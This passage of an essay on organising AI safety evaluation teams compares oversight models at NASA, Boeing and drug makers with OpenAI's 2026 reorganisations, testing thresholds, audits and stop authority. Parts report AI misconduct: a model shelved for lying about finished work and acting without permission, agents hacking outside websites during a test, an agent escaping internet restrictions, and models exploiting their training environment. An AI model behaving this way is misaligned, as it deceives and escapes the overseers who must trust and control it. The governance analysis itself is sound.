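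If the manager and the technical authority disagree, they take the dispute to the next level of both chains of command, and if necessary to NASA's administrator. The manager may proceed in the meantime but must tell the next level up. A lone engineer who loses the argument in the project's own meeting can therefore still have it reviewed higher up.

In June 2006, NASA's chief engineer, Christopher Scolese, and its head of safety, Bryan O'Connor, advised against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might again break off the tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway. The two officials did not appeal, because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

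Griffin overrode the objection openly. He heard it from the people who held it and accepted responsibility for rejecting it. The safe landing doesn't prove him right, since a launch can be too risky and still succeed, but nobody had played down the objection before it reached him.

The rest of the shuttle's record can't show whether the hybrid prevents accidents. NASA lost two shuttles in the first 113 flights and none in the remaining 22. If the risk per flight had stayed the same, the chance of no loss in the last 22 would still have been about 68%. NASA also changed the fuel tank and inspected the shuttle in orbit, so even a clear improvement could have had other causes.

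### The power to reject a batch of medicine

A drug company's quality unit has a stronger formal position than Boeing's representatives or NASA's technical authorities. US manufacturing rules require every maker of finished medicines to have one, and give it authority to approve or reject ingredients, packaging, procedures and each batch of finished product. It must also review production records and make sure any error has been fully investigated.

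A batch stays in the factory until the quality unit approves it. If the unit has unanswered questions, it can withhold its signature, and the production manager has to answer them. Heron's evaluator has no such power if her company launches on the planned date unless someone senior objects. She has to persuade a senior person to object before her doubts have any effect.

The law also backs the unit's decisions. Medicine made in breach of the manufacturing rules is legally "adulterated", even if nobody finds anything wrong with the tablets. Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can examine the factory's records, and the government can seize products or prosecute. A production manager who ignores the quality unit therefore risks legal consequences as well as an internal dispute. Rejecting one batch is also usually much cheaper than cancelling a product, so a quality unit can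 refuse fairly often without threatening the whole business. An evaluator who has to accept or reject an entire model can't reject a small part at a time.

However, the rules leave the company in charge of the unit's pay and promotions. The unit's legal authority did not keep adulterated drugs from leaving a GlaxoSmithKline factory in Cidra, Puerto Rico. Cheryl Eckard, a quality manager the company sent there in 2002, found serious problems and urged her superiors to stop shipping products. The factory kept shipping, and she lost her job in 2003. In 2010 a GlaxoSmithKline subsidiary pleaded guilty to distributing adulterated drugs made at Cidra, and the company paid $750 million in criminal and civil penalties. Eckard, who had sued as a whistleblower, received about $96 million of that.

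The factory's quality unit always had the legal power to reject those drugs, but it needed managers who would accept a rejection, and they faced no serious penalty until years later. The case eventually became expensive for the company because Eckard took her evidence to outsiders.

### Testing the analogy

Drug inspectors have written specifications, and aircraft inspectors have learned from years of accidents how wings and engines fail. AI evaluators have few specifications and little experience of failures to draw on. But aviation inspectors also face new functions. MCAS was one, and Boeing answered a good question about it by saying that it broke no requirement. Evaluators in any field should be required to report serious doubts that existing rules don't cover. An AI company can require this without waiting for agreed standards.

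Boeing's representatives act for a regulator that can take back the work it delegates to them, and a quality unit's rejection is legally binding. Heron's evaluators act only for their employer, which could withdraw any veto it gave them before the next launch. A rule giving evaluators the authority to stop a release is therefore weaker in an AI company than in a drug factory. NASA's arrangement is easier to copy because it depends mainly on NASA's own rules about who pays, who rates and who may waive a requirement. It still needs an administrator who will listen to dissent, which organisational structure cannot guarantee.

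AI companies also have less time to settle disputes. The representative who asked about repeated activation of MCAS did so about nine months before the FAA approved the aircraft, which left plenty of time for a second opinion. When releases come a month or two apart, a dispute that has to go through four levels of management may still be unresolved at launch. An AI company could use NASA's two chains, but it would need to set a short deadline for each step. It would also need to decide beforehand whether to hold the launch until the dispute is settled, because if it doesn't hold the launch, the developers can get their way by answering slowly.

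Several of the lessons don't depend on a regulator, a rulebook or a long schedule. A company can let evaluators work beside developers while someone outside the product organisation rates them and sets their pay. It can then ask the evaluators who makes those decisions in practice. It can put a person with no launch target in charge of thresholds and exceptions. Columbia's safety staff could attend the meetings but could not run their own analysis. A company can fund its evaluators to do this, so that they can challenge the developers' conclusions without borrowing the developers' data and staff.

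## Choosing where the evaluation team sits

Heron's maker has to put its evaluators under a product team, a research group, a separate safety division or the board. The table compares these four placements, assuming the team has the same people, budget and tests in each. The differences are tendencies, and an unusually good or bad manager could reverse most of them.

| | Product team | Research group | Safety division | Board |
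|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Best on customers and launch plans | Best on training and unfinished models | Good if it has written rights of access | Strong formal rights, few informal tips |
| Early influence on design | Strong on features, weak on training | Strongest | Some, if developers invite it | Little |
| Speed | Fast | Fast | Slower, because work changes hands | Slowest |
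| Career prospects | Promotion for shipping | Promotion for research results | Its own ladder, with few rungs | Few senior posts |
| Power to stop a launch | Persuading a manager who wants to launch | Can often stop training, but not always a product | Can object to the chief executive as an equal of product | Can stop anything, if directors meet in time |
| Main source of pressure | Launch date and sales | Training schedule and pride in the model | Chief executive | Directors and shareholders |

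Evaluators who sit further from the developers generally have less information but more protection from the launch schedule. Their power to stop a launch neither rises nor falls steadily with distance. A head of research can halt a training run immediately but may have no say over a product built on last month's model. The board can stop both, but if it meets every quarter and the company releases a model every month, most launches will happen between meetings.

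Career prospects are easy to overlook because they affect people slowly. An ambitious evaluator in a safety division of 12 people will probably find her next job elsewhere in the company, and she may avoid offending managers there long before she applies. Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, who had run OpenAI's team for assessing catastrophic risks, made such a move in 2025 when he joined a team working on healthcare applications, according to Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*. Nothing suggests that the prospect of moving affected his earlier judgement. But a company that wants evaluators to be blunt with product managers should make sure that they can be promoted without those managers' help.

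### The case for embedding

A safety team that first sees a model at the end of development can find its problems, but by then the developers have made many of the decisions that caused them. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI's head of ethics just quit* gives this as the main argument for putting safety researchers alongside developers. Suppose Heron's developers plan to train it on a large collection of laboratory troubleshooting guides. An evaluator on their team can ask them, before training starts, to leave the guides out. If she first sees Heron four months later, she can only ask the company to filter Heron's answers, hold the model back or pay for more training. The company will find filtering very attractive by then, whether or not it works well enough.

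Embedded evaluators also hear things that nobody writes down. A separate team may have the right to see every document, but it has to know which ones to ask for. A separate team is also easily left out of meetings, as NASA's safety staff were on the night before the Challenger launch.

However, giving early advice gives the evaluator a stake in the result. If she persuaded the developers to drop the troubleshooting guides, she will want to believe that this made Heron safer, so someone else should judge whether it did. Access to information also doesn't guarantee that she can pass it on. Boeing's representatives knew about problems with MCAS and did not tell the FAA.

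An evaluator can also, like NASA's technical authorities, have most of the benefits of embedding without reporting to the developers' manager. The laboratory experiments with advisers offer some support for this arrangement, because taking a side biased the advisers' private estimates but sitting beside the client made no clear difference.

### The case for separation

When the head of safety and the head of product disagree, they can take the argument to the chief executive. If a single manager is responsible for both safety and progress, that manager may settle the conflict alone and report only the outcome. The manager could be honest, able and deeply worried about safety, and the chief executive would still not hear both sides. For the person who has to decide on a launch, this is the best reason to keep the two jobs separate.

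Separate evaluators also have less to lose when they report bad news. In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported more violations when the factories no longer chose and paid them. A central team can also combine results from different risk areas. Heron might be slightly too weak at both biology and hacking to worry the biology or security specialists, yet still endanger a laboratory by helping an attacker break into its ordering system.

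The usual reply is that a company can easily deprive a separate team of resources or dissolve it. OpenAI announced its Superalignment team in 2023 and pledged 20% of the company's computing power to it. The team, led by Jan Leike and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, worked on how to control future AI systems far more capable than people. According to Obsolete, Fortune later reported that the team never received the promised computing power. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

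The losses continued. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in April 2024, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people across most tasks) and that only about 16 remained by August. He thought people were "individually giving up". The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that OpenAI closed its AGI Readiness team in October 2024 and its Mission Alignment team in February 2026.

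Superalignment did long-term research and did not test models for launch, so its history can't show whether separation makes findings more accurate. But a public promise and the backing of one of the company's founders did not secure its computing power. Evaluators who depend on research leaders for computing power are only partly separate from the research side. Heron's maker would have to give its evaluators a computing budget that nobody in research could take back halfway through a test.

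### OpenAI's reorganisation in July 2026

OpenAI chose integration. On 10 July 2026, Wired reported that the company's safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, in a new post as vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving after two years in the job. He had worked on model alignment (making models behave as people intend) and tests for dangerous abilities. Saachi Jain replaced him, at first as interim head, and reported to Glaese. Glaese reports to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* in the newsletter aidatumpoint.

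This put safety under research rather than under a product team. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, led the ChatGPT business, an appointment CNBC reported on the same day, so Jain's manager didn't have to meet ChatGPT's sales targets. However, Jain's manager's manager was responsible for the research that produced the models her staff had to judge.

Mark Chen said it was important to integrate safety work with frontier model development and give it "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. In a staff memo quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI was training models "at a much faster cadence", that release cycles had shortened greatly, and that safety therefore involved bigger coordination challenges than ever.

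He had a point about coordination. Evaluators can wait a week for an answer from another department if their company takes a year over each model, but that wait uses a sixth of the time if it takes six weeks. A shorter cycle also puts more pressure on whoever has to keep training on schedule, though, and Glaese now had authority over both the schedule and the people who might need to interrupt it. Critics cited by The Next Web argued that a safety team inside research has less independence and less leverage to delay or block a product.

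After the move, OpenAI still had formal steps to complete before a launch. In November, it described its Safety Advisory Group and the board's safety committee as part of the process, but said only that its decisions at each stage "may be reviewed" with the advisory group. If the group doesn't review a decision, Jain's reporting line matters more, because a dispute about that decision may never leave research.

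### Did OpenAI disband its Preparedness team?

In December 2023, OpenAI created a dedicated Preparedness team as part of its first framework for catastrophic risks (OpenAI, 2023). On 17 August 2026, the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). Senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks, according to Constantin (2026, *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks*). Nobody appeared to have lost a job, but no single team now had an overview of all the risks.

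OpenAI denied the report. "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," a spokesperson told several outlets, adding that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its story. Constantin's article was published before anyone asked OpenAI for comment, which the article's publisher later called a mistake.

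In both accounts, different people lead the work on different risks, so the accounts agree on more than the headlines suggest. They differ on whether those people still form a team. Several specialists who report to one head of safety could be a team in practice if they share a budget, compare results and argue about one another's conclusions. If they work in different departments and have no contact with one another, the company loses most of the benefit of a team, even if it still calls them one.

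The change may also have been smaller than it sounded. In April 2025, a spokesperson told Obsolete that OpenAI had already distributed preparedness work across several teams and brought its governance together under the Safety Advisory Group. The company hired Dylan Scandinaro from Anthropic in February 2026 to lead Preparedness. After the July changes, he moved to working on the implications of AI that can improve itself, according to Adnkronos' *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli*.

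He was the third head of Preparedness to change jobs in about two years. OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Mądry to work on AI reasoning in July 2024, and Candela took over and left the following spring. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role at OpenAI "who was empowered at all". A new head takes over the position but still has to build the trust and knowledge that make colleagues listen, so a company that changes the head every year will have weak evaluators wherever it puts them.

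The title itself had some value because the governance framework OpenAI published in May 2026 has separate heads of safety systems and Preparedness, each of whom can propose changes to the rules. If one person now does both jobs, the company has lost a second senior specialist who could disagree.

Facebook had a similar argument about its civic integrity team, which worked on election misinformation and political violence. The company dispersed the team in December 2020, a month after the US presidential election. Frances Haugen, a former member who later gave thousands of internal documents to the press, told the television programme *60 Minutes* that the company had dissolved the team once the election was over. Facebook replied that it had merged the team into a larger central integrity group to apply its methods to other subjects, such as health.

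Both descriptions could be accurate. A larger group can spread good methods, but its members also take on other priorities, and there may be nobody left whose main job is to say that an election is going badly. The attack on the US Capitol followed in January 2021, but it had many causes, so we can't tell from it whether the old team would have made a difference. When a company says that a team's work continues elsewhere, it should be able to name the person who now has each of the old team's powers. For evaluators, these include the power to choose tests, keep a threshold, and take an objection to the chief executive.

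### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

After July, OpenAI slowed down twice within three months, which should have become harder if placing evaluators under research silenced them. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August, describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The pause covered the latest models OpenAI meant to release, and its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold.

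Glaese defended the delay in public. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports her saying that the company had to bring its training runs up to the new requirements, and that however long that took, "that's how long people are unable to proceed with their workloads". This is good evidence for Mark Chen's side of the argument, because Glaese was responsible for those runs, and a head of safety outside research would have had to persuade someone to stop them.

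On 28 September, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Astra was better than earlier models at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Jain told the Wall Street Journal that it was worse in two ways (the report appears in Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*). It was more deceptive about what it had and hadn't done, and it went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. The announcement came one day before OpenAI's annual developer conference, where it had often launched products.

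Evaluators under a research executive reported a serious problem, and the company gave up a launch because of it. This shows that a safety team that reports to research can stop a model. It is much weaker evidence that the placement works well, because the company had other strong reasons to be careful that month.

The month of the Astra announcement would have been a terrible time for OpenAI to release a model known to exceed its instructions. In July, hundreds of the company's agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face while trying to complete a cybersecurity test. The Australian government and the United Nations later found that OpenAI's agents had got into their websites too. A week before the announcement, OpenAI had paused training on its most capable models because an agent had got past its internet restrictions. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ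 reports* notes that Sam Altman, the chief executive, had just endorsed a call for the industry to slow down. Florida's attorney general was also asking a court to halt the development of ChatGPT.

Suppose a company under that much scrutiny would hold back such a model 90% of the time if its evaluators reported to research, and 95% of the time if they were separate. Both numbers are invented. Someone who thought the two placements equally good would learn almost nothing about which is better from seeing the model held back, since the company would nearly always have done that under either placement.

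The faults were also ones that customers would notice. A business doesn't want an agent that lies about having finished a job. Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that Altman, speaking on CNBC, called the decision part of the "normal course" because the model would not have been good for users. Customers would not complain in the same way about a model that gave a novice too much help with a pathogen, so the sales department would have less reason to support a finding like Heron's.

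Shelving Astra may also have been a smaller sacrifice than it appeared. OpenAI had released its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, less than a month earlier, and it hoped to use the same base model for later versions. It still gave up a more capable product just before its conference, and Mowshowitz praised it for the decision and for being open about it. David Robinson resigned around the same time because he thought the company moved too fast. His view is compatible with OpenAI having stopped one launch.

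A case involving a profitable model, a quiet month and a danger that customers can't see would give better evidence about where the team should sit. We would also need to know about findings that somebody softened before they reached Jain, and we can't learn about those from a shelved model.

Under a plan OpenAI has since set out, the research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist should approve the safety case for a training run, the structured argument that the run is safe enough. Mowshowitz wanted to add the board and members of the technical staff, so that the approvals would not all come from one level of management. His suggestion matters more after the July reorganisation, because the head of safety now reports to a research executive and the three approvals may not all be independent.

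Research leaders also have a say in who keeps a job. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reproduces the public explanation, "a note from our research leaders". The leaders wrote that the three had broken rules on sensitive information and that the decision had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. The researchers warned that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking openly. Whoever is right, evaluators at OpenAI have now seen its research leaders publicly defend dismissing safety researchers.

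### Placement at other developers

Other large developers have divided the work differently. Google's 2025 technical reports on its Gemini models describe safety tests by people outside the model development team. Those evaluators give the developers only high-level results and withhold the test questions, so that nobody can train the model to pass. The developers also run their own tests during training. Heron's maker could copy this with little effort by withholding 50 of its 200 questions from the developers.

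Anthropic has put testing and oversight in different parts of the company. Its Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities such as hacking, belonged to the policy side in 2025. The Responsible Scaling Officer oversees the company's safety policy, and in October 2024 Anthropic gave that post to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. Testers could therefore work outside research while one of the leaders of research judged the evidence.

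Microsoft set up a central AI Red Team in 2018 to attack products that other teams had built. In November 2023, Meta broke up its Responsible AI team and moved most of the members to the group building its generative AI products, which is closer to placing evaluators in a product team.

These arrangements date from different years and may have changed, since reporting lines are easy to redraw. The descriptions also leave out some of the most useful facts. For example, an evaluator "outside the model development team" might still get her annual rating from an executive who runs that team and several others.

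### Dividing the duties

A company can decide where its evaluators sit task by task, rather than placing them all together. Tasks that would suffer badly if the evaluator heard about a problem a month late belong near the developers. Judging the finished model belongs with people who did not build or repair it, so that nobody is assessing something they helped to make.

| Work on Heron | Where it belongs | Reason |
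|---|---|---|
| Advising on training data | With the developers | Advice is cheapest to follow before training |
| Repairing the filter for dangerous requests | With the developers | The work needs daily access to the system |
| Running the 200 questions | Either, with 50 questions kept back by separate staff | Developers need quick results, but could train towards the test |
| Setting the 70% threshold and the time limit | Separate | A small change can turn a warning into a pass |
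| Writing the finding and signing it | Separate | The writer should have no repair or launch date to defend |

The company must then choose who manages the separate staff. At Heron's maker, the heads of product and research are ruled out, which may leave a chief risk officer, the general counsel or the chief executive. A risk officer with no launch target is usually the best choice, if the evaluators can also reach a director. The chief executive is a poorer choice, because the same person would rate the evaluators and decide on the launch that their finding might delay. If the chief executive closely controls every other executive, the evaluators should report to a board committee, and somebody else should handle their holidays and expenses.

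Evaluators on a separate team need to sit with the developers for part of the week and get automatic notice when anyone changes the model. Otherwise the developers will soon learn that they can win an argument by mentioning something the evaluators haven't heard about.

A small company may have only four or five evaluators, too few to split into two groups. It can swap them between risks, so that the person who repaired Heron's biology filter judges its hacking tests and a colleague judges the filter. The internal auditors' rule of waiting 12 months before judging one's own work would be hard to follow here, because a company that releases a model every month would lose that person's judgement for a dozen launches. Swapped evaluators may be lenient with each other's work, so the company should bring in an outsider for the risks that could do the most harm.

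A company can easily drop a duty without noticing when it reorganises. It should therefore assign each duty to a named post and tell the board whenever a post is empty or its holder gets a new manager. For example, if Heron's maker merges its safety and research departments next summer, somebody should have to record who is now responsible for the 70% threshold.

Before approving an organisation chart, the company can test it on a finding it already has. It can trace Heron's 14 unfinished questions from the evaluator's notes to the chief executive and identify who, at each step, could remove them from the summary without her knowing. If that person has a launch date to meet or a model to defend, the duty is still in the wrong part of the company.

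## Protecting evaluators and their findings inside the company

Heron's maker can put its evaluators in the right department and still lose a finding if a manager elsewhere can replace the lead evaluator, shorten the test or rewrite the summary. The company needs a rule against each of these actions. It should protect the evaluators first, then their tests and findings, and finally the launch decision, because an agreed threshold is of little use if the head of product can replace the person responsible for it.

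### Appointing and dismissing the lead

The lead evaluator chooses the tests, assigns the staff and signs the findings. A head of product who appoints her can pick someone agreeable and never need to ask her to change anything. A committee of the board should therefore appoint her, set her pay and approve any dismissal, as boards already do for heads of internal audit.

A fixed term of three or four years would help an evaluator keep her post after an unpopular finding. One-year terms give less protection. OpenAI's leadership can reappoint members of the Safety Advisory Group when their year ends, which keeps experience in the group, but a member who wants to stay needs the approval of the executives she advises.

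A company can get around this safeguard without dismissing anyone, by offering the lead a more attractive job, cutting her staff or giving her most important tests to another department. Obsolete reported that OpenAI did not publicly announce either of the changes of Preparedness head in 2024 and 2025. Candela wrote cheerfully about becoming an "intern" in his new team, so he may well have wanted to move. But when nobody has to explain a move, outsiders can't tell whether the lead chose it. The committee should have to approve transfers and large budget cuts as well as dismissals, and a director should speak to a departing lead without executives present.

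### Keeping launches out of pay

An evaluator's bonus, rating and promotion should not depend on a launch date or sales. This removes the most direct reward for a mild finding, but product managers can still influence her pay if the company asks them for yearly comments on her work. They might describe her as "difficult to work with" without mentioning Heron. Her own manager can ask them whether her findings were accurate and arrived on time, and leave their opinion of her manner out of the rating.

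Shares are harder to deal with. The company could pay evaluators in cash instead, but if the share price then tripled, its best evaluators would want to move to research. Extra cash would help keep them, but a fast-growing company may not want to spend it.

A company can also change the developers' incentives. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out early guidelines for the evidence a company should have before it continues a large training run. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a Chinese report on the guidelines, the senior managers in charge of a run should be accountable for its safety case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews. This gives managers a reason to invest in safety, but also a reason to want the safety case to look good and the incident log to stay short, so the people who write the log need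 protection from them.

### Fixing the test before anyone sees the score

Before each test, the evaluators should file the threshold, time limit, number of attempts and their plan for unclear results, in a system that records the date and keeps every version. If someone later wants to raise Heron's threshold from 70% to 75%, the new figure can apply to the next model. The evaluators can mention the argument for 75% in Heron's finding, but they should still report the result against 70%.

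According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, nine developers' policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, have capability thresholds. These describe a dangerous ability but don't specify which test score would suggest that a model has it. A company that sets only the description in advance can still argue about the score after seeing it. OpenAI also sets "indicative thresholds" for its automated tests in advance.

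A company can also set the threshold so high at the start that no model will reach it. Someone who isn't working on the launch should ask what the previous model scored and what an expert would score. If Heron's predecessor got 60% and a working biologist gets 75%, the company would need a very good reason to set the threshold at 90%.

OpenAI has also written down when it might relax its safeguards. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable protection, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must acknowledge the change publicly and keep its protections stronger than the other developer's. Agreeing on these conditions in advance is better than inventing an exception during a launch, but OpenAI would still have to judge the overall risk just after a competitor's release,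 when it would feel the most pressure to respond.

### Guaranteeing time to test

With a minimum testing period, a model that arrives late delays the launch instead of shortening the evaluation. Heron's maker might promise 15 working days, or about three weeks. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major model releases come roughly every 110 days, so testing would take up about a fifth of that interval. If releases came every six weeks, it would take up half.

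Developers can meet such a deadline on paper by handing over an unfinished version and changing it on day 12. The period should start only when the evaluators have the version the company intends to release and the computing power to test it. If the developers then change the model, the evaluators should get extra time for the tests the change affects.

A small update doesn't need three weeks of testing, but someone has to confirm that it is small. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers updates with "unexpectedly significant" gains in ability, which a company can discover only by testing. A manager's guess isn't enough. OpenAI, for example, wrongly expected its April 2025 update to GPT-4o to be subtle. A company could use a short standard set of tests to decide which updates need the full three weeks.

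### Answering a finding without editing it

Once the evaluator has written her finding, only she should be able to change it. Managers can reply underneath, and she should have to approve the translator's summary. If the head of product thinks the 14 unfinished questions are a technicality, he can say so in a signed reply, and the chief executive can read both views.

The rule against editing findings doesn't stop a manager from asking the evaluator to "think about the tone" before she writes them, which can make editing unnecessary. Managers can also send her 40 factual corrections, or write a separate "launch brief" that covers the same results. The company should keep every draft and comment, and allow only one summary to go to the decision-makers. The evaluator should accept corrections when managers are right, and note what she changed.

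An evaluator may also disagree with her own team lead. Any evaluator or developer should be able to attach a page of dissent to a finding and have it sent, unaltered, with the finding to the chief executive and the board committee. This protects people against pressure from inside the safety team, which a separate reporting line does not remove.

OpenAI does part of this. It documents the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information. An evaluator can therefore find out whether her doubt affected the recommendation, if she thinks to ask and the summary is detailed enough. Sending her the final version automatically would be more reliable.

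Mowshowitz lists "Dissents (pre-mortems)" among OpenAI's guidelines for safety cases. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that a plan has failed and explain why. This makes criticism easier because everyone has to contribute some, but a reader may then be unable to tell a serious worry from one invented for the exercise. Dissenters should therefore state how likely they think the problem is and what evidence would change their minds.

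### Stopping a launch and overruling the stop

Heron's maker could require the lead evaluator's signature before a launch, as a drug factory requires its quality unit's approval. If she didn't sign, Heron would stay on hold until she changed her mind or the chief executive overruled her. Managers then couldn't get Heron launched by answering her questions slowly.

OpenAI has introduced a similar default for training. When its monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). Under the September guidelines, any senior reviewer should also be able to veto a training run, and a run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.

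OpenAI's published rules for launches give the safety side less power, since the Safety Advisory Group cannot "filibuster" a leadership decision. One reason may be that a mistaken hold on a launch can cost weeks of revenue, while a false alarm in training can delay work by a few hours. An evaluator whose only option is to block the whole launch may also hesitate to use it. The lead at Heron's maker should have smaller options, such as holding back the biology features or limiting the first release to certain customers.

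A company can make stop authority almost useless by narrowing what it covers. If the rule applies only to "launches", somebody will eventually avoid it by calling a release a preview. The rule should apply whenever anyone outside the development team gets access, including the company's own staff.

The chief executive still needs the power to override a stop, because evaluators can be wrong or too cautious. To do so, the chief executive should sign a document that identifies the finding, gives the reasons for rejecting it, and sets conditions and an expiry date for the override. The board committee should receive this document and the original finding before the launch, because afterwards directors can only withdraw a product that customers already use.

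Executives may avoid writing an override by deciding that the risk is acceptable. Under the OpenAI Frontier Governance Framework, the company does not release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough protection. But the Preparedness Framework lets the chief executive or a delegate accept "any residual risks", so the person bound by the limit can also decide whether a model is within it. A director should compare that decision with the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and treat any difference as an override.

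### Keeping repairs and judgement apart

The person who judges a fix should not be the person who made it, but separating the two roles does not work if both people report to the manager who promised the fix by a set date.

It also fails if the person judging the repair tests only the examples that revealed the fault. Suppose Heron gave dangerous advice on five questions and a developer adjusted the filter until it blocked all five. The filter might still miss the same questions in French. The person judging the repair needs examples that the developer has never seen.

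### Who signs off at the large developers

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group advises, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board can reverse the decision. The group also decides whether the Preparedness Framework covers a model when that is unclear, and its chair makes the group's final decisions when needed. The staged reviews that OpenAI described in November 2026 did not change who has final authority.

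Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group, describes a larger role for the board's Safety and Security Committee. It says the committee "supposedly" has an effective right to approve the company's actions, including the power to halt a release. This would be stronger than a power to reverse decisions, because the company could not act until the committee agreed. The campaigners call the July 2026 escape of OpenAI's models the most significant test of this arrangement so far. They trace the problem to two months earlier, when models in training learned to exploit their training environment. A committee that saw only launch documents would therefore have found out too late.

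OpenAI's rules for changing its Frontier Governance Framework also matter, because an executive who dislikes a limit may try to change it. Several senior people, including the general counsel and the executives, can propose an update, and the legal department runs the process. The company presents important changes to the board committee "for oversight" and publishes them, with reasons, within 30 days. It does not promise to wait for the committee's approval, and a launch could happen before the public sees the new rule.

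The Preparedness Framework may soon change more substantially. In August 2026, The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that OpenAI was rewriting it.

Anthropic divided the decision differently in the 2025 versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer both had to agree that a model's safeguards were good enough. Before going ahead, they had to share their decision and the evidence with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps to choose Anthropic's directors. This gave the directors a chance to object. But the officer was also an executive, so the independence of the second approval depended on who held the post. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so anyone relying on these rules should check the latest version.

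Google DeepMind's 2025 Frontier Safety Framework required a corporate governance committee to find a model's safety case adequate before release if the model had reached a critical level of ability. A committee can be harder to pressure than one executive, but each member can also leave the difficult question to the others. The company would need to record each member's vote to show who had accepted the risk.

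### Internal audit

Somebody has to check that executives follow these rules. Internal audit could do it, but Schuett, who proposed internal audit for AI developers, warned that senior management could capture the audit function. Executives could do this without overt pressure, by including the head of audit in their meetings and plans and giving that person some hope of joining their ranks.

Gomez and colleagues addressed the practical questions, starting with what the auditors should examine. They distinguished between the model, the technical and organisational systems around it, and the company's governance.

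| Level | A question about Heron | How fast the answer goes out of date | Cost | Delay to launches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Would the 200 questions detect a dangerous model? | Fast | High | High |
| Systems | Does the filter work in everyday use, and do the logs record its failures? | Moderately fast | Medium | Medium |
| Governance | Did anyone change the threshold or the summary without authority? | Slowly | Low | Low |

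A governance audit is the cheapest way to detect softened findings, and the company can do it without interrupting a launch. But an auditor who checks only the paperwork could approve a fully documented test whose time limit was far too short. Gomez and colleagues thought that combining all three levels gave the most durable assurance but cost the most in total.

An in-house audit team keeps secrets inside the company but is closer to its managers, while an outside firm is more independent but has to see sensitive material to be useful. Gomez and colleagues saw advantages in combining the two, with a head of audit on staff who brings in outside specialists. For Heron, the head of audit could examine the threshold records and hire a biologist for a week to review the questions.

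If major releases come every 110 days, an annual audit would cover about three at once, and all three models might already be in use. More frequent audits would catch problems sooner but take up more of the evaluators' time. Gomez and colleagues recommended auditing different subjects at different frequencies. Heron's maker might audit its override rules once a year, check the biology tests before each major launch, and have software report every threshold change immediately.

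Auditors also need access to information, from organisation charts and policies to interviews, incident records, logs and code. With only the charts and policies, they would probably have missed the Boeing engineers who were still reporting to their old supervisors. The other material is more useful, but leaking it would do more harm. To limit that risk, a company can let auditors read it in a secure room for a limited time, or give the most sensitive parts to only one or two of them.

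### What European and Californian law requires

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Gomez and colleagues, a company that signs must define, assign and document responsibility for checking whether it manages systemic risks adequately. The results must go to the board or an equivalent body. The company can choose employees or outsiders to do this, so the code encourages internal audit but doesn't require an internal audit department.

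OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework assigns oversight under the European code to the board of the company's Irish subsidiary. The framework describes "ongoing legal and compliance reviews" of OpenAI's risk management but does not mention an internal audit function. A subsidiary's directors can provide real oversight only if they can get full findings from the parent company and have time to question the people who wrote them.

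California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, which took effect in January 2026, protects employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not prevent or punish certain disclosures by these employees to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to people inside the company who have authority over them or the power to investigate the problem.

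The employee must have reasonable cause to believe either that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that the developer has broken the Act. A catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

Heron's evaluator might struggle to meet the first test with 14 unfinished questions. The second might help her more, because the Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If the company publishes a system card that hides her doubt, she could argue that the card is misleading. A translator who only writes the summary might struggle to show that she is one of the employees the law protects.

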